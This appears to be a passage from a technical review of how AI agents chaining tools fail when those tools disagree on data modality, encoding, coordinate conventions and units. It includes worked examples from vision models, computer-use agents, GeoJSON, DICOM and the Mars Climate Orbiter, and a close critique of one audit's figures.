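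Even an accurate condition does not specify which object the user meant. If the photograph shows two dogs, a flawless mask of the wrong dog passes. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) builds this distinction into a test of agents that issue refunds and take other consequential actions. An agent that reads that charge C1 was $49.99 has not established the amount of charge C2, even if C2 was also $49.99. The test's scoring software therefore records where each fact came from and which charge, user or other entity it describes. A schema can declare that a field holds the amount of a charge, but it is written before anyone knows which charge a particular call will concern.

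## Modality and encoding: what kind of data a field carries

Two tools can both use a field for a dog's segmentation mask and still fail to exchange it, because one writes a PNG file and the other accepts only a list of corner points. Even when both use the same file format, their pixel values can measure different things. A schema that declares the field only as a string or an array doesn't specify the encoding or what the values measure.

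### Modality, media type and encoding

A field's modality is the kind of data it carries, such as a colour image, a depth map (the distance from the camera at each pixel) or a label map (a number at each pixel that identifies an object). A media type is the standard name of a file format, such as `image/png` or, for medical scans, `application/dicom`. The encoding is how a tool writes the data into the field. For example, it might use base64, which represents binary data as plain text, or give only a file's address.

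| What the field describes | Modality | Media type | Encoding | JSON type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph of the dog | Colour image | `image/png` | base64 | string |
| Distances in the same scene | Depth map | `image/png` | base64 | string |
| The photograph, stored on a server | Colour image | `image/jpeg` | File address | string |
| A scan of the dog's leg | CT scan | `application/dicom` | File address | string |

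Some files record their own modality. A DICOM header has a modality field, with values such as CT and MR, but software must open the file to read it. A PNG header gives the width, height, bit depth and colour type, which can distinguish a colour picture from a single-channel one, but not a greyscale photograph from a depth map.

### A depth map that passes as a photograph

Suppose a tool, `estimate_depth`, returns a single-channel 16-bit PNG in which each pixel holds a distance in millimetres. In one image, a dog is 2,000 mm away and the wall behind it is 5,000 mm away. The agent passes the file to `fix_exposure`, which is designed to increase the contrast of dull greyscale photographs. Pixel values in a 16-bit PNG can go up to 65,535, so the depth map looks almost black. `fix_exposure` stretches the values to the full range, which changes the dog's to 0 and the wall's to 65,535. A third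 tool that reads distances then places the dog at the lens and the wall 65.5 metres away, even though every call was schema-valid and every file was a valid PNG.

The opposite mistake can be harder to spot. If a `blur_background` tool that needs a depth map receives a greyscale photograph instead, it will treat the dark parts as near and the light parts as far. The result looks right for a black dog in front of a white wall, but if the dog is white and on a dark sofa, the tool blurs the dog. Ma and colleagues' ComfyUI workflow failed for a similar reason, when a network trained on depth maps received a drawing of edges.

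No adapter can turn the depth map back into a photograph, because the depth map has no colour data. A client that has the photograph can run a depth estimator on it, but the resulting distances are a model's guesses, because the photograph doesn't record distance.

### Channel order and value range

Colour images usually store three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Most software writes them in that order (RGB), but OpenCV, a widely used vision library, defaults to the reverse (BGR). A tool that expects BGR will read a red RGB pixel, `[255, 0, 0]`, as blue. Grey pixels have three equal numbers and look the same either way, so a test on a greyscale picture would not reveal the mistake. Tiwari and colleagues report that vision servers often fail silently when tools disagree about channel order. Their audit counts channel mismatches together with mismatched dimensions, so it gives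 no separate rate for channel order.

The numbers may also run from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1. If a tool expects 0 to 1 and reduces anything higher to 1, orange, `[255, 128, 0]`, becomes `[1, 1, 0]`, which is yellow. Adding `"maximum": 1` to the schema would block that call, but no upper bound would block the opposite error. If a tool expects 0 to 255, `[1, 0.5, 0]`, which is orange on the 0-to-1 scale, becomes nearly black.

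Glama's *ParaView MCP Server* is a copy of the code that connects the visualisation program ParaView to MCP. The description of its `set_color_map` tool specifies RGB order and a range of 0 to 1, but the declared type is only a list of objects, and the server script passes the colour values on without checking their range.

### Five formats for one mask

In their 2025 audit of public vision servers, Tiwari and colleagues found that segmentation tools returned masks in five incompatible formats. The table compares them, using a plain black-and-white pixel grid as the reference.

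| Format | What a receiver also needs | Is a pixel grid recoverable after conversion to this format? |
|---|---|---|
| Address of a mask file | Access to the file, and its format | Yes, if the file format is lossless |
| Run-length encoding | Width, height, scan order and the first colour | Yes |
| base64 tensor (the raw numbers of an array, written as text) | Shape, number type and axis order | Yes |
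| Polygon outline | Width, height and a rule for pixels on the edge | Only if the outline follows every pixel edge and the format allows holes and separate pieces |
| Per-pixel label map | A list of what the labels stand for | Yes for one mask; for several, only if they don't overlap |

A black-and-white mask can be converted between run lengths, tensors and PNG files without loss. But a tensor may instead hold probabilities, such as 0.7 for a pixel that probably belongs to a dog. Converting that tensor to run lengths requires a cut-off, which discards the probabilities.

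Run-length encoding lists how many pixels of one colour come in a row before the colour changes. Take a mask four pixels wide and three high, with 1 for the dog:

```
0 1 1 0
0 1 1 0
0 0 0 0
```

COCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, has its own version of this encoding. As hotcoco's *Mask Operations* explains, COCO scans down each column in turn. The count starts with the background, so this mask becomes `[3, 2, 1, 2, 4]`. A decoder that scans along the rows instead produces a different picture:

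```
0 0 0 1
1 0 1 1
0 0 0 0
```

Both masks contain four dog pixels, so a tool that measures the dog's size would return the correct answer, but a tool that removes the dog would damage the photograph. The decoder also needs the mask's dimensions, which Roboflow's *Datasets Utils* takes as a separate argument, width first. Within the kwimage library, `size` means height then width in the file that handles masks, and width then height everywhere else.

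Polygons are harder to convert without loss. A tool can fill in an outline to produce a pixel grid, but sloping edges become staircases, and the original corner points can't be recovered. Converting pixels to an outline is exact only if the outline follows every step, and tools often simplify the outline to save space. A copy of the COCO mask code on Hugging Face lists a function that converts polygons to run lengths but none for the reverse.

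A label map splits exactly into one mask per label. Combining masks into a label map works only if they don't overlap, because each pixel holds one label, and a pixel on a dog's collar belongs to both the collar and the dog. Treating a label map as a picture can also corrupt it. Suppose 0 stands for the lawn, 1 for the dog and 2 for the ball. A tool that shrinks the map by averaging neighbouring pixels will mix the ball's 2s with the lawn's 0s, producing 1s around the ball's edge and so labelling those pixels as dog.

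Schema validation catches some of these mismatches, such as a file address passed to a tool that expects an array of run lengths. But file addresses, base64 tensors and COCO's compact run lengths are all strings, and polygons and run lengths can both be arrays of non-negative numbers, so confusing one with another can pass validation. The receiving tool may still detect the error. A web address contains characters that base64 doesn't use, so a strict decoder rejects it. The polygon `[120, 80, 360, 80, 360, 400, 120, 400]`, read as run lengths, covers only 1,920 of the 800,000 pixels in a 1,000-by-800 photograph, and a decoder that checks the total would return an error. A wrong encoding is therefore more likely to stop a workflow than a wrong modality, because the receiving tool can still read a file of the wrong modality.

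### What MCP and JSON Schema can declare

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already labels some results. Images and audio in the `content` field consist of base64 data and a media type, and a link to a file may also have a media type. For images and audio, these labels identify the format and encoding but not the modality, because a photograph, a depth map and a mask can all be `image/png`. MCP's optional annotations for such items cover only the intended audience, priority and modification time.

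Tool arguments have no equivalent of these labelled items, so an image has to be passed to the next tool as a string or some other JSON value. A model that has received an image as input can't write out its bytes, which is one reason to pass an identifier such as `img_4821` instead.

Structured results have a similar gap, because the specification by Model Context Protocol gives `structuredContent` no media type of its own. The developer can label strings inside it with two JSON Schema keywords:

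```json
"depth": {
  "type": "string",
  "contentMediaType": "image/png",
  "contentEncoding": "base64"
}
```

JSON Schema's *Media*, a guide to these keywords, explains that the receiving application uses them to choose a decoder. A client could also compare them across tools. If one tool returns `image/png` and the next expects `image/jpeg`, the client can convert the file before calling the second tool.

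But both keywords are annotations, and Wright and colleagues forbid validators from decoding such strings by default, so the word `hello` would pass as the depth map above. The keywords also apply only to strings, so they can't describe a label map written as rows of numbers. A third keyword, `contentSchema`, can describe the structure of a string's contents, but only for media types that map onto JSON's data model. It can therefore describe a JSON document inside a string, but not the pixels of a PNG.

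Even a client that processes every schema keyword could not determine a field's modality, because a field called `photo` could have the same type, media type and encoding as one called `depth`. Tiwari and colleagues propose adding a `modality` field to schemas.

### The ParaView-MCP and ALITA cases

Tiwari and colleagues studied five systems more closely, using logs, schemas and sample output from 100 to 150 calls each. One was ParaView-MCP, which lets a language model operate ParaView. They report that it embedded binary textures in nested JSON, and that general-purpose visualisers could not read the textures because they lacked support for decoding the base64 and rebuilding the RGB colours. By their account, this encoding mismatch was visible because the visualisers failed to parse the data. They don't say how often this happened.

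The system's own paper and code don't support this account. *ParaView-MCP* (Liu, Miao and Bremer, 2025) describes sending viewport images to the model and using a second MCP server to send a mesh to the 3D program Blender. It doesn't mention textures in JSON or visualisers that failed to read them, though it does note that MCP was not designed to handle ParaView's native return values. In the code that Glama hosts, almost every tool returns a short status message, and the tool that exports a mesh saves it to a file. Liu and Miao (2025) released version 0.1 of the software on 29 April 2025. Tiwari and colleagues may have tested a different version or logged data from another program. The mechanism is plausible, but the case is weak evidence that it occurred in ParaView-MCP.

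The hosted code does contain a smaller mismatch. The function `get_screenshot` declares a string return type but returns an image when it succeeds. Its description is "Image data or path", which specifies neither the modality nor the encoding.

Liu and colleagues also report that the agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, misread the data's values. A user wanted a scan of a bonsai tree to look like a real tree. The agent coloured the low densities brown and the high densities green, although the leaves are less dense than the trunk. A second prompt fixed the leaves. On other occasions the agent switched between several wrong colour maps without finding the right one, even though it could see each result. A schema can't prevent this error, because both the right and wrong colour maps are valid under it.

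ALITA, another of the five systems, is a general-purpose agent that writes many of its own tools. Tiwari and colleagues sampled 143 of its toolchains and report that 18.4% gave malformed responses. Their definition covers any response that

- is not readable JSON,
- omits a required field such as `box`, `mask` or `caption`, or
- has structurally valid fields with incompatible meanings.

A parser would catch the unreadable JSON, and a schema that lists the required fields would catch the omissions. Only the incompatible meanings could count as semantic mismatches. Tiwari and colleagues don't break the figure down, so incompatible meanings could account for anywhere from none to all of the 18.4%. They name inconsistent image-resolution data and differing field names as frequent triggers, and a validator can usually detect differing field names easily. The percentage also looks wrong, because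 26 of 143 toolchains would be 18.2% and 27 would be 18.9%.

ALITA's published design matches the audit's description only in part. The agent starts with a web-browsing component and writes other tools as it needs them, which fits the audit's statement that schemas appear at run time. But it has no built-in tools for segmentation and captioning, so the sampled chains presumably relied on tools that ALITA wrote during the test, or on a modified version of ALITA. ALITA also runs each new script and keeps it as a tool only if it produces the expected result. That check can catch broken output, but it doesn't test how another tool will interpret the result. ALITA's published evaluation scored final answers to questions, including 100 about medical images, so the scores can't be used to confirm or refute a failure rate for the intermediate steps.

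## Coordinate conventions, scale and units

A detector and a cropping tool may handle the same photograph in the same file format, agree that a `box` field marks the dog, and still disagree about where the dog is. Spatial numbers can only be read with a coordinate convention, the set of choices that links them to a place. Take an invented photograph, 1,000 pixels wide and 800 high, and the point `[200, 100]`:

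| Choice | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and axis direction | Top-left corner, y increases downward: 100 pixels below the top | Bottom-left corner, y increases upward: 700 pixels below the top |
| Axis order | x, then y: 200 across, 100 down | y, then x: 100 across, 200 down |
| Scale | Pixels: 200 across, 100 down | A grid from 0 to 1,000 on each axis: 200 across, 80 down |
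| Reference image size | The full photograph: 200 across, 100 down | A copy half as wide and half as high: 400 across, 200 down |

All of these points lie inside the photograph, so a range check would accept every reading.

Boxes also need a box format, real distances need a unit, and three-dimensional data need a handedness. If x points right and y points up, z points towards the viewer in a right-handed system and away from the viewer in a left-handed one. A tool that uses the wrong handedness produces a mirror image.

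Tiwari and colleagues report a failure in SPORT, a multimodal agent, whose depth estimator returned an image with a "left-handed coordinate origin". A segmentation tool misread it, which led to misaligned overlays and invalid paths. The description is unclear because handedness is a property of a set of axes, not of a single point such as an origin. The tools may have used different axis directions, which would require flipping the coordinates, or different origins, which would require shifting them.

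### One box, four readings

The same audit found three box formats among public vision servers: a corner with a width and height, two opposite corners, and a normalised format based on the centre. Some tools also put y before x. Here is what the box `[100, 50, 200, 150]` covers under four readings, all in pixels from the top-left corner:

| Reading | Horizontal extent | Vertical extent | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
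| Top-left corner, width, height | 100 to 300 | 50 to 200 | 30,000 |
| Two corners, x first | 100 to 200 | 50 to 150 | 10,000 |
| Two corners, y first | 50 to 150 | 100 to 200 | 10,000 |
| Centre, width, height | 0 to 200 | −25 to 125 | 30,000 |

Intersection over union, a common measure of agreement between two boxes, is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. The two-corner box (x first) lies entirely inside the corner-and-size box, so their score is 10,000 / 30,000, or 1/3. If the two-corner box's axes are swapped, the new box and the original share 2,500 of the 17,500 square pixels they cover, for a score of 1/7.

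The `box` schemas in the dog task would accept this array under any of the readings. Only the centre reading puts part of the box outside the image, 25 pixels above the top, so a range check on the box's edges would catch only that misreading. JSON Schema can't express this check because it has no keyword for subtracting half of one number from another. The receiving tool would have to calculate the edges itself, and a tool that trims boxes to fit the image would hide the error.

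Whether a range check catches a given confusion also depends on where the object is. Suppose a tool reads two corners, `[x1, y1, x2, y2]`, as a corner and a size. It puts the right edge at `x1 + x2`, which is beyond the image width `W` when

`(x1 + x2) / 2 > W / 2`

The left side of this inequality is the object's horizontal centre, so the check catches the error when that centre is in the right half of the image or, by the same argument, when the vertical centre is in the bottom half. It misses the error for objects centred in the top-left quarter, such as the one in the worked box.

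The opposite confusion can produce an impossible rectangle. If a tool reads `[x, y, w, h]` as two corners, the right edge is to the right of the left edge only when `w > x`. A tool that checks the order of the edges would detect the error for a small object far from the left side, but not for a large object near the top-left corner.

A developer who knows both formats can write a simple adapter that converts `[x, y, w, h]` to `[x, y, x + w, y + h]`. The conversion is exact and reversible.

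### What vision models document

Many agents use a vision-language model as the detector, so the model's own convention matters. Claude and Gemini use different ones.

According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, Claude returns pixel positions measured from the top-left corner, with y increasing downward. These positions refer to the image Claude processes, which may be a smaller copy of the one the developer sent. On the standard tier, neither side of the processed image may exceed 1,568 pixels, and the image may use at most 1,568 visual tokens, one for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels.

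Shrinking a 1920×1080 screenshot to 1568×882 would satisfy the side limit but use 56 × 32 = 1,792 tokens, which is over the token limit. Claude therefore works with 1456×819, which uses 1,560 tokens. If Claude returns an x of 1,400, the correct position in the original is 1,400 × 1920 / 1456, or about 1,846. A developer who assumed a width of 1,568 would get 1,714 and miss by 132 pixels.

According to Anthropic, the most common cause of misaligned coordinates is overlooking that an image can be shrunk to fit the token limit even when both its sides are within the length limit. For example, a scanned A4 page of 1075×1520 pixels is resized to 924×1307. Claude then pads the bottom to a height of 1316. Dividing by 1316 instead of 1307 when scaling coordinates back to the original image would shift a point at the foot of the page by about 10 pixels.

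On the high-resolution tier, the 1920×1080 screenshot fits without resizing, so switching models can change the scale of every coordinate by a factor of 1.32 while the tools' schemas stay the same. A developer can guard against this by shrinking images before sending them, or by setting `oversized_image` to `error`, which makes the service reject any image it would otherwise shrink. Rescaling the coordinates afterwards also works, but only if the developer knows the size of the original image. It doesn't work for PDF uploads, because the service converts their pages to images at sizes the developer doesn't control.

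Gemini has a different axis order and scale. Google Cloud's *Bounding box detection* gives its format as `[y_min, x_min, y_max, x_max]`, measured from the top-left corner on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Suppose a dog in a 1920×1080 picture extends from 480 to 960 pixels across and from 216 to 864 pixels down. The same rectangle can then appear as any of these arrays:

| Convention | Array |
|---|---|
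| Original pixels, two corners | `[480, 216, 960, 864]` |
| Original pixels, corner and size | `[480, 216, 480, 648]` |
| Claude, standard tier, two corners | `[364, 164, 728, 655]` |
| Gemini | `[200, 250, 800, 500]` |
| Centre and size, scaled from 0 to 1 | `[0.375, 0.5, 0.25, 0.6]` |

The Claude row assumes that the prompt asks for the left, top, right and bottom edges in that order. To convert Gemini's array into original pixels, an adapter reorders the numbers and scales each axis separately:

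```
left   = 250 / 1000 × 1920 = 480
top    = 200 / 1000 × 1080 = 216
right  = 500 / 1000 × 1920 = 960
bottom = 800 / 1000 × 1080 = 864
```

Because Gemini's sample schemas ask for whole numbers, each step on the grid is 1.92 pixels wide here, and most edges will convert only to within about a pixel. Skipping the conversion causes a much larger error. A cropping tool that treated Gemini's array as pixel corners would crop a rectangle 600 pixels wide and 250 high instead of 480 wide and 648 high, and the two rectangles would have an intersection over union of 0.21.

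Google Cloud's code samples differ in how much of this they include in the schema. The Node.js schema limits the array to four items and gives their order in a description, but doesn't mention the 0-to-1,000 scale. The Go and Java schemas declare only an array of integers, without a length or description.

### Agents that operate screens

An agent can also operate a computer by choosing where to click on a screenshot. The model sends coordinates to a tool that moves the mouse, and if the two use different coordinate conventions or scales, the agent can click the wrong button.

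Google's *Computer use* describes a tool that returns x and y in separate named fields, so their order is clear, but developers can still misread the scale. In Google's example, Gemini returns an x of 450 and a y of 120. On a 1440×900 screen, the correct click is at (648, 108), and using the raw numbers would put it 198 pixels too far left. The page tells developers to convert from a 1000×1000 grid, but elsewhere it states that the model "predicts pixel coordinates", which could lead someone to skip the conversion.

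Browserless' *Gemini Computer Use Integration* calls unscaled coordinates the most common mistake when developers adapt code written for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, which return pixel coordinates. Browserless, which sells browser hosting, gives no figures for this. Developers can avoid the mistake by using an adapter in Google's agent development kit, documented in *Class ComputerUseTool*, that converts grid coordinates to the actual screen size. If they also scaled the coordinates by hand, they would scale the x of 450 twice, first to 648 and then to 933.

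In earlier versions of Anthropic's computer use tool, the developer declared a display width and height, and Claude returned clicks in that coordinate space, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude*. The current version rejects those fields. Coordinates now always refer to the pixels of the full screenshots that the application returns, even after Claude zooms in on part of the screen, according to *Computer use tool*. The service also rejects oversized screenshots instead of shrinking them. A declared size can no longer contradict the screenshot, but the application must still convert coordinates if its screenshots and its screen differ in size.

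In Clevrr-Computer, one of the open-source programs covered by *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, the `get_screen_info()` tool caused a fault by always reporting a display size of 1920×1080, whatever the real size. Suppose the display is 2560×1440 and a button is at (2400, 1333). A model that scales its answer to the reported size will click at about (1800, 1000), which is 600 pixels too far left and 333 too high. The error shrinks towards the top-left corner, so a test on a menu there could succeed. A bounds check would also pass, because the wrong position is still on the screen. On a display smaller than 1920×1080, some clicks would fall outside the screen and reveal the fault.

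High-density displays can cause a similar error. On a Mac with a Retina display, a screenshot may have twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system that positions the mouse. A button at (1400, 800) in a 2880×1800 screenshot is then at (700, 400) in the mouse's 1440×900 space. Using the screenshot's coordinates would put the click near the bottom-right corner of that space. Anthropic lists this ratio among the causes of clicks that are consistently off in one direction.

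Rounding usually has a much smaller effect. In UI-TARS-desktop, another program in the study of screen agents, one component uses JavaScript's `Math.round` and another uses Python's rounding rule. JavaScript rounds 100.5 up to 101, while Python rounds exact halves to the nearest even number, which gives 100. Both round 101.5 to 102. The results therefore differ only for some exact halves, and only by one unit. A one-pixel difference matters only at the very edge of a button, but one unit on a 0-to-1,000 grid is almost four pixels on a screen 3,840 pixels wide.

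Scroll amounts also need a unit. Claude's tool measures `scroll_amount` in mouse wheel clicks, while Browserless lists Gemini's equivalent as `magnitude_in_pixels`, with a default of 300. An adapter that copied a 3 from Claude's field into Gemini's would barely move the page. The adapter in the program autoMate replaces a requested scroll of 200 pixels with a system value of 500. Both sides use pixels there, so the error is a defect in the adapter rather than a unit mismatch.

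### The traffic and radiology cases

Tiwari and colleagues attribute two of the failures in their case studies to coordinates and scale. One occurred between SUMO, a traffic simulator, and YOLOv5, an object detector. By their account, SUMO returned boxes in screen pixels, YOLO expected coordinates normalised to the source image, and neither tool declared its convention or the aspect ratio. They found "projection conflicts or axis mismatches" in 27.6% of 134 pairs of calls (37 pairs).

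Tiwari and colleagues' definition of misalignment is unclear. They define it as projected boxes that don't overlap, "with overlay errors exceeding 15% of box area", but the 15% threshold is redundant if the boxes don't overlap at all. If exceeding the threshold was enough, a box 100 pixels wide would count as misaligned after a sideways shift of 16 pixels, and a distant car 20 pixels wide after a shift of four. The 27.6% could therefore be total misses, small offsets or a mixture.

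The audit also doesn't explain how SUMO and YOLOv5 exchanged boxes. SUMO models vehicles on a road network and ordinarily gives their positions in metres, so other code must project the vehicles onto a rendered view to get pixel boxes. YOLOv5 takes images and returns boxes, so it doesn't normally receive boxes from another tool, although its training labels use a normalised centre-and-size format.

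The stated cause also doesn't fit the failure rate well. If one tool always sent pixels and the other always read them as fractions of the image, nearly every pair would fail, because a pixel position of 480 would mean 480 image widths to the right. Some code was probably converting the coordinates correctly in most cases. For example, a converter that assumed a fixed aspect ratio would work for some screen sizes and fail for others. The case is reasonable evidence that the system had alignment problems, but weak evidence that undeclared conventions caused all of them.

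The other case, FHIR-MCP, linked the segmentation of medical scans to written reports. (FHIR is a standard for exchanging health records.) The problem was pixel spacing, the physical distance between neighbouring pixels. A nodule 10 pixels wide measures 7 mm if the spacing is 0.7 mm. A tool that assumes 0.5 mm would report 5 mm and underestimate the nodule's area by about half, because area depends on the square of the spacing. In a clinic that follows up nodules of 6 mm or more, the patient would miss a follow-up.

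Tiwari and colleagues report scale mismatches in 14.9% of 108 captioning outputs and link them to "hallucinated diagnoses and false negatives". No whole number of outputs gives that percentage, since 16 would be 14.8% and 17 would be 15.7%. They checked the errors against radiologists' notes, but the two works they cite there date from 2021 and 2023, before MCP was released, so neither can describe this system. Their bibliography does list a framework called MCP-FHIR, but its title mentions health records and clinical decisions, not images.

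A scale error can explain a false negative, as in the nodule example, but it is less clear how it would produce an invented diagnosis unless a wrong measurement crossed a diagnostic threshold. The DICOM format has a standard field for pixel spacing, but a mismatch can still arise when a tool extracts the pixels and discards the header, or resizes the scan without updating the spacing. The client could repair either error if it still had the original file and knew about any resizing.

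### Axis order in maps and medical scans

Geographic software differs in whether it puts longitude or latitude first. *The GeoJSON Format* (Butler, Daly and colleagues, 2016) defines a standard for geographic data in JSON. A position consists of longitude and latitude, "precisely in that order", in decimal degrees and in the WGS 84 reference system, which GPS also uses. An optional third number gives the altitude.

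Other standards put latitude first. Martin, in *Question regarding position definition in RFC 7946 vs. ISO 6709 / RFC 5870*, quotes a reader who noticed this in ISO 6709, which covers writing geographic locations, and RFC 5870, which covers `geo` links. A message on the same mailing list, *Why (lon, lat) in GeoJSON vs (lat, long) in GeoURI RFC 5870* (2021), asks whether there was a good reason for GeoJSON's order or whether it just creates "an unnecessary trip hazard" for people used to `geo` links.

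GeoJSON puts longitude first, so Paris is `[2.35, 48.86]`. A tool that expects latitude first would place it in the Indian Ocean, off the coast of Somalia. Latitude can't exceed 90 degrees, so a range check would catch the same mistake for Tokyo, at `[139.7, 35.7]`. It would miss the mistake for any place within 90 degrees of the Greenwich meridian, including New York and all of Europe and Africa.

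A shared standard can settle conventions without a separate field for each. A tool that declares its output to be GeoJSON also specifies the coordinate order, units and reference system. But this covers only what the standard defines. Butler and colleagues advise against adding a fourth number to a position because its meaning would be ambiguous. Some software had used it for a timestamp, and some for a distance along a route.

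Medical scans have a similar problem with left and right. Radiologists usually view a cross-section as if from the patient's feet, so the patient's right side appears on the left of the screen. Some brain researchers use the opposite layout. File formats also define their axes differently. In DICOM's patient coordinates, x increases towards the patient's left and y towards the back, whereas in NIfTI, a common format for brain scans, x increases towards the right and y towards the front. In both, z increases towards the head.

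Under DICOM's convention, a lesion at (40, −20, 10), in millimetres, is 40 mm to the left of the origin and 20 mm in front of it. A tool that used NIfTI's convention would place it 40 mm to the right and 20 mm behind. Negative numbers are normal in both systems, so a sign check wouldn't catch the error, and a brain is symmetrical enough that the wrong side may look plausible. Declaring the handedness wouldn't help, because both systems are right-handed. The adapter has to reverse the signs of the first two numbers, which it can do only if it knows the direction of each axis.

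### Units and the Mars Climate Orbiter

The best-documented failure caused by mismatched units is the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999. It involved no AI, but two programs used different units for the same quantity, as in the refund example.

The Mars Climate Orbiter regularly fired small thrusters to slow its spinning reaction wheels, and each firing slightly changed its course. A program on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file, which the navigation software used to estimate the trajectory. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the program wrote the values in pound-seconds, but the navigation software read them as newton-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so an impulse of 10 pound-seconds, or 44.5 newton-seconds, was read as 10 newton-seconds.

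The errors were small but accumulated over nine months, partly because the firings occurred 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected. The navigators planned for the spacecraft to pass 226 km above Mars at its first closest approach. About an hour before arrival, they estimated that the altitude would be as low as 110 km. Afterwards, using the corrected units, they calculated that it had been 57 km. The spacecraft needed to stay at least 80 km above Mars to survive.

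Unlike the vision tools in the audit, this interface had a declared convention. A written specification defined the file's format and required newton-seconds. The developers of the ground program didn't follow it, and NASA found no sign that anyone had tested the program end to end against the specification. A field that states the unit, like the `coordinate_system` field that Tiwari and colleagues propose for spatial data, has the same weakness. If the ground program had labelled its output "newton-seconds", the label would have been false and the navigation software would have accepted it.

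The team found the files' format errors much sooner. For the first four months of the flight, these errors and incorrect data on the spacecraft's orientation kept the navigators from using the files. Engineers fixed the problems by April 1999. Within a week, the navigators noticed that the correctly formatted files seemed to underestimate the effect of the firings, but they didn't identify the cause. Most of the thrust was perpendicular to the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and their measurements directly showed only motion along that line. They also reported the discrepancy by email instead of through the project's formal procedure for anomalies.

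The spacecraft's own software also calculated the velocity changes, using the correct units, and routinely sent the results to Earth, but the navigators didn't know this until long after launch. NASA concluded that comparing those results with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error.

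## How often mismatched meanings cause failures

A single well-documented mismatch caused the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter. It is harder to establish how common such failures are when AI agents chain tools, partly because "how common" can mean either the share of compositions that a mismatch spoils or the share of failures that mismatches cause. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 compositions and 50 fail, 30 of them because of a mismatch. Mismatches then cause 60% of the failures but spoil only 3% of the compositions.

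Tiwari and colleagues state that over 60% of the composition failures in their audit of vision servers came from outputs that were schema-valid but semantically mismatched. If that were true of tools in general, mismatched meanings would be the main obstacle to chaining them.

### How the audit worked

Tiwari and colleagues selected 91 vision servers from MCPServerCorpus, a public collection of 13,942 MCP servers. They used automated queries followed by manual review, selecting servers based on their schemas, input and output types, and tool names. They then annotated each server on nine aspects of how well its tools combine. The section they cite for the selection rules contains only background and definitions, and they never list the nine aspects, so another team couldn't repeat the selection or the annotation from the paper alone.

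They also built validators, programs that each test for one kind of fault. The paper reports some results as validator detections and others in a table of common failure patterns:

| Problem | Validator detections | Common failure patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Schemas or data formats that don't match | 78.0% | 62% |
| Coordinate conventions undeclared or inconsistent | 24.6% | 87% (undeclared) |
| Mask and image differ in size or channels | 17.3% | not listed |
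| No run-time validation against the schema | not listed | 89% |
| Conversion scripts outside the declared tools | not listed | 41% |

Most of these percentages measure exposure to mismatches, not failures. An undeclared convention does no harm if both tools happen to use the same one, or if something converts the values, as the scripts in the last row do. In AgentOrchestra, for example, Tiwari and colleagues found an undeclared script that renumbered objects and rescaled boxes between a segmentation tool and the next tool. This adapter makes the system harder to inspect, but it also means that a developer noticed the mismatch and dealt with it.

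If tools were split evenly among the audit's three box formats, two tools picked at random would use different formats two times out of three. With five mask formats, they would differ four times out of five. These mismatch rates would equal the failure rates only if developers paired tools at random and no code or model ever converted between formats.

### Where the 60% could come from

The claim about composition failures appears in only one sentence, in the part of the paper that proposes new schema fields, and not in the abstract or any table. Tiwari and colleagues give no count, denominator or confidence interval for the figure. They don't define a composition failure or explain how they decided what caused one.

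Annotating servers one at a time can't produce composition failures, because somebody has to run the tools together. The paper gives counts from such runs only in its case studies. Four of the five include enough information to estimate the number of problems:

| System | Problems | Sample | Semantic mismatches, by the audit's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO and YOLOv5 | 37 | 134 pairs of calls | All |
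| ALITA | about 26 | 143 toolchains | Unknown share |
| FHIR-MCP | about 16 | 108 outputs | All |
| Blender-RCP | 22 | 97 compositions | None (outdated references and cache conflicts) |

That makes about 101 problems, of which between 53 and 79 (52% to 78%) were semantic mismatches. "Over 60%" would be correct for these systems if at least eight of ALITA's 26 malformed responses had incompatible meanings. This is a reconstruction, since Tiwari and colleagues don't say they calculated the figure this way. They also chose the systems for variety, not at random, and there is only weak evidence that undeclared conventions caused the SUMO and FHIR-MCP failures. The 60% is therefore best treated as an impression from a few vision systems, not as an estimate for vision servers, let alone for tools in general.

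### Checking the audit's other numbers

The two coordinate figures in the first table contradict each other. The 87% counts servers that leave their convention undeclared, but Tiwari and colleagues define the 24.6% as servers whose conventions are undeclared *or* inconsistent, and that group can't be smaller than the first. The caption of the table that lists 87% also gives 24.6% for undeclared conventions. The figures would be compatible if the 24.6% instead counted servers in which tests found an actual error.

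The paper also gives two format figures, 78.0% for servers with at least one schema misalignment and 62% for "schema format divergence", without explaining the difference. It credits the validators with both.

Some of the percentages can't be shares of 91 servers. Twenty-two servers would be 24.2% and 23 would be 25.3%, so no whole number of servers gives 24.6%. The mask figure of 17.3% falls between 15 servers (16.5%) and 16 (17.6%). The percentages in the table of common patterns do fit. For example, 62% is 56 servers and 87% is 79.

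The confidence intervals may help explain the odd figures. The Wilson formula, a standard method for such intervals, gives the published range of 16.90% to 34.36% for a rate of 24.6% and a sample size of 91. Tiwari and colleagues therefore seem to have calculated the interval from the percentage instead of from a count of servers. The 24.6% could be an average over repeated tests, but the paper presents it as a share of systems. A second table gives a narrower interval, 17.5% to 33.4%, for the same result.

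The sample size is also uncertain. The introduction says that 46 of the 91 servers analysed were vision deployments, but the rest of the paper treats all 91 as vision servers. The number 46 may come from the security tests. The paper says these tests covered 47 servers, but their confidence intervals match a sample of 46. Neither 24.6% nor 17.3% corresponds to a whole number of servers out of 46 either.

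Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure agreement between annotators, though several categories require judgement. For example, one annotator might count two box formats on a server as a misalignment, while another might accept them because the server's own code converts between them.

In MCP, the model or the client carries values from one tool call to the next. The paper instead says that MCP keeps each tool's output in "context objects", a shared memory in which a later tool can look up an address such as `context.frames.t1.objects[0].mask`. It also says that MCP inserts conversions between tools whose schemas differ. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes three things that an MCP server can offer: tools, resources (data to read) and prompts (reusable templates). Its description includes no shared memory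 of this kind.

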